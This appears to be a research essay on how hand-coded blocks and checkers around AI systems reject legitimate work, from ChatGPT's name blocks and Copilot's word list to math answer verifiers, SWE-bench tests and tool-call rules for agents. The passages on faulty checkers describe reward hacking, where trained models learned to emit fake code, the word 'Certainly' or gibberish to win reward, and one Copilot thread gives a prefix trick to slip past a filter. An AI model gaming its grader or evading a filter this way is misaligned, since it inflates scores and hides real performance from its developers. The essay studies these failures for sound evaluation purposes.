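Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied this distinction in replies to hateful or false posts. One post calls the Covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and a reply repeats the phrase to say that the claim is inaccurate. A filter that listed "experimental gene therapy" would block both. Replies often repeat the words they object to. Across 1,826 pairs of posts and replies, the longest run of words a reply shared with its post averaged 3.4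 words.

Making an exception for words in quotation marks would not help much. People often leave them out in informal writing, and anyone could add them to get an insult past the filter. A language model can at least take the rest of the sentence into account. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, still wrongly classified 20% of the replies to hate speech as hateful, but Gligorić and colleagues reduced such errors by explaining the distinction in the prompt. A word list cannot be improved this way, and neither can rules that match patterns in an AI agent's commands.

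Names cause a similar problem, because many people can share the same name. Suppose one of 500 people with the same name asks a company to stop its chatbot from discussing them. A rule that blocks the name also blocks text about the other 499. The rule would have to check other details, such as a person's job or home town, to tell them apart.

### ChatGPT and "David Mayer"

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, it stopped partway through its answer, deleted what it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." This suggests that a separate check stopped the text when the name appeared. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including the name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, and that the names of two law professors,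 Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. It did not explain the other names, which led to speculation. Mind Matters quotes a suggestion that the people named had asked for limits on information about them. One of them, Guido Scorza, sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a theory that a member of Islamic State had used "David Mayer" as an alias.

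Another report in the AI Incident Database casts doubt on some simpler explanations. The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cites work by both professors, but ChatGPT did not stop at the names of other authors cited in the lawsuit. It also did not stop at the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

Whatever the reason for the block, it also affected people who merely shared a listed name. One user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and it would not acknowledge the new name. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. It also points out that a website owner could prevent ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a listed name to it.

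OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer" about a week after the first questions appeared on Reddit. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that David Faber, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain still produced an error after that fix. OpenAI was still blocking names as plain strings.

### Google Photos and "gorilla"

Google Photos, an app released in May 2015, uses a neural network to label users' pictures and make them searchable. Within a couple of months, it had labelled selfies of Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* quotes a spokesperson saying that Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and was taking immediate action.

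Google immediately stopped the app from applying the label. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the company said its training data had not included enough photos of Black people. An executive also promised longer-term work on which words need care when labeling photos of people, and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

In 2018, Google confirmed to WIRED that it had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the 2015 incident (the article is in the AI Incident Database). It was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". A Google spokesperson said image labelling was an early technology and "nowhere near perfect".

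Here the network chooses a label for a picture, so the difficulty doesn't come from how a word is used in a sentence. The rule blocks the label without checking whether it is correct, so it blocks it on a tourist's photo of a real gorilla as well as on the mislabeled selfies. This failure is easy to overlook because someone who searches for "gorilla" and gets no results may conclude that they never saved the photo.

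The block was still in place eight years later. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) attributed this to companies' fear of repeating the mistake, despite great advances in image recognition. The Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* describes the block as still in place "nearly a decade later", but describes no new test.

### Copilot's forbidden words

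GitHub Copilot applied a list of 1,170 blocked words to both the code programmers wrote and the code it suggested. NYU reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist there, found the list inside the product. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which are codes that software can compare without having the words themselves. A user whose suggestions stopped therefore could not simply read the list to see why, so the list lacked one of the usual advantages of a hand-coded rule.

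The list was meant to block offensive language, but it also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were meant to avoid embarrassment rather than protect users. He suggested that, altruism aside, nobody wants to be "the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone awry".

A programmer complained in a bug report on GitHub's forum, *Copilot stops working on gender*, that Copilot stopped working on code containing "gender" or "sex". These are ordinary field names in software that stores information about people. The programmer guessed that GitHub feared biased suggestions about gender, and acknowledged that the problem might look like an edge case. But someone in the fashion industry replied that age and gender were integral to their data.

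Another reply suggested getting around the filter by adding "x_" to the front of a word. If this works for "gender", it presumably works for a slur too, so the filter would stop an honest programmer who typed "gender" but miss someone who disguised a slur.

The archived thread shows no response from GitHub. GitHub's more recent *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions describes filters that block harmful or offensive content and insecure code, but not the rules they apply. The safety tests it lists cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and similar risks, so they mainly detect harmful content that the filters miss.

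### A word list applied to training data

None of the three companies published how often its blocklist was wrong. Better figures exist for a word list that researchers used on training data rather than output. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers used to train language models such as T5. The "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words" was written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete, which can offer another suggestion when one is blocked. The researchers used the list to remove every page from C4 that contained even one of its words.

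*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares versions of C4 with and without this filter. The filter reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, but removed 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for those that remained. This may be partly because a longer document has more chances to include a listed word. If harmless documents contained a listed word every 10,000 words on average, the filter would remove about 4% of those with 430 words and 39% of those with 5,000.

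Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the documents the filter had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The other 69% of documents were not necessarily harmless, because a document about politics can also be hateful. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. The filter was therefore right about most of this small sample, but it also removed a substantial amount of legitimate writing.

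The filter also removed documents in some dialects of English much more often than documents in others. The audit used a statistical model, trained on tweets and US census data, to assign each document to its most likely dialect.

| Most likely dialect | Documents the word list removed | Share of the documents that remained |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
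| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The dialect labels are uncertain, since a model trained on tweets may misjudge longer web pages. Even so, the gap is large, and it is hard to see in the average loss of 7.6% because so few documents belong to the first two groups. One likely contributor is that the list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves, and the filter removes pages containing it regardless of who wrote them. The filter also misses hateful writing that avoids the listed words. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build training sets from web pages, and warned that models trained on the filtered text would work less well for the groups it excludes.

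Later audits found similar differences in more recent web pages. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the same list to pages collected in 2024, and it removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to publish their filtering code, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a recent model's training data was filtered with such a list.

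*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate how often the filters are wrong in general. The verdicts of two trained guardrails agreed moderately with the word list's, so trained filters may also react to alarming words.

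False rejections are even harder to notice in training data than in a product. No one gets an error message when a filter discards their page, and someone who later finds that a model handles their dialect badly can't trace the problem to a word list.

### When a blunt block is reasonable

A company that has just insulted its users, or received a credible legal threat, may need to act the same day. Adding a word or name to a blocklist takes minutes, whereas retraining a neural network takes much longer and cannot guarantee that the system will never output it.

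A wrong label can also do far more harm than a missing one. Suppose a photo app applies the label "gorilla" to 10,000 pictures, ten of which show people. Blocking the label removes 9,990 correct labels to prevent ten insults. Many people would accept that, because users can still find their photos by scrolling, while the insult is degrading and may be impossible to take back.

In 2015, Google could have hidden the label only in pictures where the software detected a person, but this narrower rule might have been unsafe. One of the improvements Google promised was better recognition of dark-skinned faces, so the rule might have depended on the part of the system that had failed.

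Lists are also useful as a first screen. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of 6,178 technical terms to find text relevant to biological weapons so that it could be removed from training data. The list caught about 98% of the relevant documents in two tests, but only 58% of the documents it flagged in one test and 44% in the other were relevant. Used alone, it would have discarded roughly one harmless document for every relevant one. A second, more careful check could restore many of the harmless documents, and it would only need to examine the flagged ones.

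The case for an emergency block weakens if the system behind it improves. If only one in 10,000 "gorilla" labels were wrong, the same block would hide 9,999 correct results to prevent one insult. Knowing whether the system has improved requires measuring its current error rate. Google could do this without showing the label to users, by having staff review the labels the network assigns to a set of test pictures.

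Companies have little incentive to remove blocklist entries. Removing one helps many users slightly, and they may not know it existed, while a single new mistake could bring back the bad publicity. The "David Mayer" block was unusual because the block itself caused the embarrassing publicity, and OpenAI removed it within days.

It would help to store each entry with the incident that prompted it and a review date, much as a ripple-down rule is stored with its original case. Without that record, a maintainer who finds "gender" on a list of 1,170 words cannot tell whether someone added it because of a real complaint or on a guess, and the safest choice is to leave it there.

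## Answer checkers that mark correct answers wrong

An answer checker passes an output only if it matches an answer that someone has already approved, whereas a blocklist stops an output that matches something forbidden. AI developers use answer checkers to score and train language models on mathematics and programming. The checker does not usually filter what users see, but its results during training determine which answers the model becomes more likely to give. A false rejection can therefore discard a good answer and also change the model's later answers.

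### From a boxed answer to a verdict

The usual checker for mathematics is a rule-based verifier, a program that compares a model's final answer with a reference answer. It first extracts the model's answer, which developers normally tell the model to put in a box. It then normalises both answers, for example by deleting spaces and writing all fractions the same way, and compares them. The simplest verifiers only test whether the two texts are identical. Others also test whether two numbers are equal within a small tolerance, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. The verifier returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

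*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a problem on which this procedure fails. Two acute angles satisfy sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and the model has to find β. The reference answer is π/4. The model answered 45°, which is the same angle, and the verifier marked it wrong. If the verifier deletes the degree sign when it normalises the answer, it compares 45 with π/4, or about 0.785, and finds two different numbers. A rule for converting degrees to radians would help, but the verifier would have to apply it only to angles, because a length of 45 does not equal a length of π/4.

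Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected many such pairs and sorted them into 31 types.

| Difference | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Order of a set | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Wording | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Rounding | 600/7 | 85.71 |

Most people would accept the first four if the question did not ask for a particular order. The fifth is debatable, since a teacher who wanted an exact answer would mark 85.71 wrong.

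A verifier that returns 0 whenever its rules fail to show that two answers are equivalent makes the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to write a mathematical answer, so such a verifier can mark correct answers wrong.

### How often correct answers fail

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic grading and found that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. Researchers describe checkers' errors using precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted. A checker with a recall of 0.90 wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten.

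The review takes its main figures from Huang and colleagues, who drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections and had language models answer them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer. Two people independently judged 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Both GPT-4o and the people assumed the reference answers were correct, so they would not have caught errors in them. The table shows the recall of three widely used verifiers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

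| Verifier | Mathematics, range over four collections | Mathematics, average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly text matching) | 0.78–0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.86–0.95 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.88–0.95 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The verifiers' precision was at least 0.99 on mathematics and 0.98 on science, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. But on science questions, where answers take more varied forms, two of the three verifiers rejected more than half of the correct answers. The verifiers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving complex problems whose answers are harder to match. A developer who tested a verifier on an older model would therefore probably overestimate how well it grades a newer, stronger one.

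Xu and colleagues had a smaller reasoning model answer each of about 250,000 problems four times, and kept only the 226,000 boxed answers that a common checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two other language models reviewed these and agreed that 38.5% were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the answers both models had approved by hand and found one mistake. The sample left out the other rejected answers, so the true share of correct answers could be higher.

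That 38.5% is the share of Prime Verifier's rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers it rejected. The model produced about a million responses. If Prime Verifier accepted nearly all of those outside the 226,000, it wrongly rejected about one correct answer in ten, which is close to the figures in the table. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that may mark 12/36 wrong because the reference is 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report a similar rate for their rule checker, which produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted) on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

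Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false rejections without anyone judging the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. If a verifier rejects the rewritten version, Xin calls the result a certified false negative, because the rewriting method guarantees that the answer is correct. For fairness, Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewriting it is claimed to handle.

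Four verifier set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them used the same Hugging Face library with different settings and gave different results for about half of the pairs. In the library's default set-up, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These results show that a model's published score can depend on a setting that papers rarely report, and that many false rejections would be easy to fix. The percentages do not measure how often real answers fail, because models do not produce every variant equally often.

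Another of the four checkers could not parse 12.7% of the rewritten answers and returned no verdict on them, but it accepted all the others. If the training software records a parsing failure as 0, those answers get the same score as wrong ones, even though the checker never judged them. The same checker also accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, but not when the reference was smaller.

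### Training against a strict checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers many questions and the checker scores each answer 1 or 0, which serves as the reward. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

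Suppose a model writes eight answers and four are correct. A perfect checker would give the correct ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If two of the correct answers are in a form the checker does not recognise, the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The two recognised answers get about +1.73, and the other six, including two correct ones, get about −0.58. Training then discourages the unrecognised correct answers as much as the wrong ones, and encourages the form the checker accepts more strongly than it would with a perfect checker. If all four correct answers were in the unrecognised form, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

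Xu and colleagues observed this loss when they trained models on 5,000 difficult questions. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong on 50% of the questions, while the reviewing models did so on only 35%. So on 15% of the questions, the model had answered correctly at least once and received no credit.

A model can sometimes adapt to an overly strict checker with little loss in performance. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of formula markup. The models first stopped using the markup, then learned the arithmetic, and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker in the same study rejected correct answers in English, the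 model answered in Chinese.

Theory also suggests that training can tolerate moderate error rates. In the model of training in *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, learning goes in the right direction as long as the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. But some of the loss may be permanent. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes an experiment that added both kinds of error to the grading of two small models, and the gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation. Egashira's models could also avoid their checker's errors by changing the markup around a number, but a model has less room to adapt if the correct answer is itself a set, an interval or a phrase.

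### What TinyV recovered

TinyV is a small language model that Xu and colleagues trained to recognise false rejections. The rules check each answer first, and TinyV rechecks only the ones the rules reject. It added about 6% overhead to training. The table gives final accuracy for two models, each trained once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules alone | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules alone | With TinyV |
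|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

For the first model, nearly all of the average gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. They had also trained on questions known to cause false rejections, so a more ordinary set of questions would probably show a smaller benefit. However, they graded the other three tests with Prime Verifier itself, so a model could lose marks there for giving correct answers in unusual forms, a habit that TinyV had preserved.

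Developers can avoid false rejections by training only on questions with simple answers, but then the model can't learn from the omitted questions, and developers can't see which correct answers the checker would have rejected. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 easily checked questions from another collection, it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, lower than when they trained it on harder-to-check questions with either checker. The two collections may also differ in other ways.

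### Checkers that accept too much

Model-based verifiers could replace the rules and can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but they tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. In Cai's comparison on MATH-500, as Gupta and Joshi report it, one such verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which was worse than the rules on both counts.

Wrong acceptances are more dangerous in training than wrong rejections because they teach the model to repeat the behavior that was wrongly accepted. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word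 and continued to do mostly sound arithmetic. Its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3% because almost every answer now earned full reward.

Real verifiers have similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier until it judged a fixed set of answers better than the original did. During training of another model, they used it to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the model being trained fell. That model had learned to produce a single opening bracket or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

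Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers with 13 kinds of nonsense answer. In the worst result, one kind fooled a small mathematics model 77.9% of the time. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were generally vulnerable, perhaps because the nonsense can influence the reasoning. The two that output only a verdict were much harder to fool. When the researchers used one of these two in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

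### Rules first, then a model

TinyV and the set-up used by Huang and colleagues are both hybrid verifiers, which send answers that the rules reject to a second judge. Answers that pass the rules are almost certainly right, so rechecking them would gain little. The rejected answers are harder to judge because many of them really are wrong. Huang and colleagues' second judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, approved about half of the correct answers in this group before any fine-tuning, but about three in ten of the answers it approved were wrong. The hybrid's overall precision on the training collection was still 0.986, because the rules had already accepted most of the correct answers.

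After training with rules alone, the model averaged 55.0 on six mathematics tests. Training with this hybrid raised the average to 57.3 but took 25.7% longer. With the fine-tuned second judge, the best score was only 55.6. The contrast was greater in science, where the rules reject more correct answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 41.4% after training with rules alone and 45.0% with a hybrid that used a different trained verifier. With the exploitable judge in the hybrid, it scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before this training.

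*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines rule checkers with a reward model, which gives each answer a score instead of a yes or no. On 750 answers to the HardVerify-Math questions, three rule checkers accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers. The reward model accepted 91.7% of them at its most lenient setting, but it also accepted 46.4% of the wrong answers. Tao and colleagues therefore use the rules to sort answers into two groups and the reward model only to rank answers within each group.

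With narrow score ranges, nonsense that the reward model rates highly can rank first among the answers the rules rejected, but it cannot outscore an answer that passed. A correct answer rejected for its unusual form also stays below the answers that passed, though it can score above the wrong ones. On tests with hard-to-check answers, a model trained with both the rules and the reward model scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for rules alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

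### Software tests that reject valid fixes

AI developers often grade models the way programmers check code, by running tests. The benchmark SWE-bench takes bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the code, then writes a patch without seeing the tests. The benchmark runs the tests that accompanied the original programmer's fix, along with older tests that check whether the patch has broken anything else. A bug can have several valid fixes, just as MYCIN's evaluators accepted several treatments for one infection, but the programmer wrote the tests with one fix in mind.

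OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which users could set an option that the software ignored. To pass, a patch had to produce a warning worded exactly like the original programmer's. The bug report did not mention a warning, and the developers had settled the wording in a discussion the model could not read.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers rating each task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. This is probably an overestimate, because OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings. It published 500 tasks that had passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new set contained easier tasks. But its scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would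 expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

The review missed many flaws. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description. A patch that fixed the problem using a function with any other name would fail before the test checked its behavior.

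The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the full 500, although the tasks OpenAI did not audit may also have flaws. The best models at the time were failing about 19% of the benchmark, so flawed tasks may have accounted for much of the apparent room for improvement.

Strict tests also favoured models that had seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release history. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed the task.

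OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes, and withdraws the recommendation. Other tests were too weak and could let incomplete fixes pass. SWE-bench Verified has this fault too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. Loosening the tests would therefore not be enough. Someone has to work out which details a correct fix needs for each task.

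## Fixed rules on the actions of AI agents

A company can discard a faulty patch before anyone uses it, but an AI agent that cancels bookings or sends refunds can do harm as soon as it acts. Developers therefore put hand-coded rules between agents and their tools. Tests of these agents provide the strongest evidence for hand-coded rules on neural networks, but they include few cases in which a rule should not be applied.

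### Checking a tool call

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "cancel ticket 4417". The language model writes the request and ordinary software carries it out. In τ²-Bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, the airline's cancellation tool accepts any valid ticket number. The policy appears only in the agent's prompt, so the model's judgment is all that prevents it from cancelling a stranger's ticket or a flight the passenger has already taken.

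Hong and colleagues changed the tool so that the agent must also supply a customer number. The software looks up the ticket's owner and cancels the ticket only if the customer number matches. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message.

The check compares two database entries and does not use the conversation, so nothing the customer says can change the result. This makes it reliable, but it could also block a valid request. For example, if a traveller's employer bought the ticket and the database lists the employer as the owner, the check would reject the traveller's request.

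Other simple rules reject badly formed requests, make the customer confirm an action on a fixed screen, or display a standard summary afterwards. More complex ones control the order of actions or track where information goes.

### Results on three benchmarks

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no requirements, and 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The team chose two of the few with checkable requirements: τ²-Bench's airline tasks and CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant. They also used the medical-records benchmark MedAgentBench, for which they had language models write a policy.

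Rules could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records, or 74% in total. Simple checks were enough for nearly all of these. The remaining requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented information and common sense.

The team then ran agents with and without the rules. The agents had the full policy in their prompts both times, and another language model played the user.

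| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable requirement, without rules | Task success without rules | Task success with rules | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Car (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.72 | below 0.01 |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 0.59 | 0.67 | below 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the rules had no effect on success. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

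The highest violation rate, 78%, came from a separate set of medical tasks. In these tasks, the simulated user tried to make the agent break the policy, and the agent wrote its own web requests instead of using purpose-built tools. With the rules on, the rate had to be zero, because the rules used to count violations also blocked them.

Task success is more informative, since rules might be expected to hinder the agent. It rose in every comparison, and the increase was significant for the car and the medical records. For the airline, GPT-5 completed only one more task out of 50 with the rules, and 50 tasks are too few to reliably detect a modest loss. Newer models would probably break fewer requirements than GPT-4o and GPT-5 did.

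### Why a block can help

An agent can fail without receiving any sign of an error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied GPT-4o mini on the same airline tasks. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. A rule that blocks the wrong change alerts the agent to the problem.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message matters too. After reading records of the runs, they concluded that an agent told which requirement it broke, and why, can often find a permitted way to finish the task. Reddy and colleagues saw a similar gain when they added four rules, which raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same result. But their rules always gave a reason when they blocked an action, so they could not separate the effect of the block from that of the explanation.

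In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five small Qwen models as agents on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Without rules, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. With rules and a message saying only that a call had not gone through, success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. When the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from either other figure.

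The effect on the agents' behaviour was clearer. With an explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of cases in which agents went on to meet the missing requirement and complete the action rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is low partly because many of the blocked actions should never have gone ahead.

An error message that explains a rule can be useful even when the action stays forbidden. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a run in which a customer wanted to cancel a booking that met none of the airline's four conditions for cancellation. The error message listed the conditions, and the agent went through them with the customer.

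Some agents cannot use the message. In one of Reddy's tasks, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents with restricted permissions, reports that runs without a blocked action succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared with 46.7% for runs with at least one. The blocks may not be the cause of this difference, because harder tasks lead to both more blocks and more failures.

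Software might also suggest a correction itself. Sankar and colleagues took 252 calls that their rules had blocked because of a wrong detail and searched for a small change that would make each one acceptable. They found one for 88 calls, and the most common change was to send a refund to the original payment method. They ran this search after the tests, so it is not known whether agents would have used the suggestions well.

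### One bad rule in a good set

Reddy and colleagues also checked how often each rule was right. They compared every blocked action with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the block as wrong if the solution included that action.

| Rule | Blocks | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
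| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Keep the number of passengers fixed | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| All five | 320 | 257 | 63 |

Four in five blocks were right overall, but 95% of the baggage rule's blocks were wrong, and they made up nearly two-thirds of all wrong blocks. The baggage rule was also one of four rules that together raised task success by 12 percentage points. An operator who looked only at task success would have kept it, and customers with valid baggage requests would still have been blocked.

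The audit was possible because the benchmark includes a correct answer for every task. A real airline has no such answer key, so its staff would have to review a sample of the actions each rule blocks.

### Who decides what is legitimate

A benchmark's policy usually determines which outcomes count as correct. If the airline's policy forbids a refund, an agent can pass the task when a rule blocks it from paying one. A rule that matches the policy exactly can therefore never be counted as causing a false rejection. These tests can expose coding mistakes like the one in the baggage rule, but they cannot show that the policy itself should have allowed an exception.

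The rules in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* blocked one of the 55 database changes in an older τ²-Bench answer key, the cancellation of a booking that met none of the policy's conditions. This apparent false rejection came from an error in the key. A later version of the benchmark corrected it so that the agent first upgrades the booking to business class, which makes it eligible for cancellation, and then cancels it. The same rules block none of the 49 changes in the current key.

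Hong and colleagues also had to fit their medical tasks to their policy. The policy required patient authorisation, which the original tasks did not mention, so the team gave the simulated users the information needed for it. This was a sensible way to test the rules, but it left out the case of a doctor whose patient is unconscious and cannot authorise anything.

Strict rules can block legitimate tasks when the policy and the tasks come from different sources. Sankar and colleagues ran their system on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents that also includes ordinary tasks. They let the agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. The system makes a closed-world assumption, which means it refuses any action that the policy doesn't permit. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to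 12.5%. The agents did as well as before only in telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes. The experiment was deliberately strict, but it shows how many legitimate tasks such a system can block when the list of permissions is incomplete.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that can veto actions that are hard to undo. Its agents did worse on some retail tasks, plausibly because customers had good reasons to request such actions. The paper adds that task scores alone don't show how many of the vetoes were wrong.

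Rewriting a policy so that software can enforce it can also create false rejections. The airline's policy says, "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it." Hong and colleagues classify this rule as unenforceable because someone has to judge what counts as asking. They suggest a developer could instead keep the compensation tools locked until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation".

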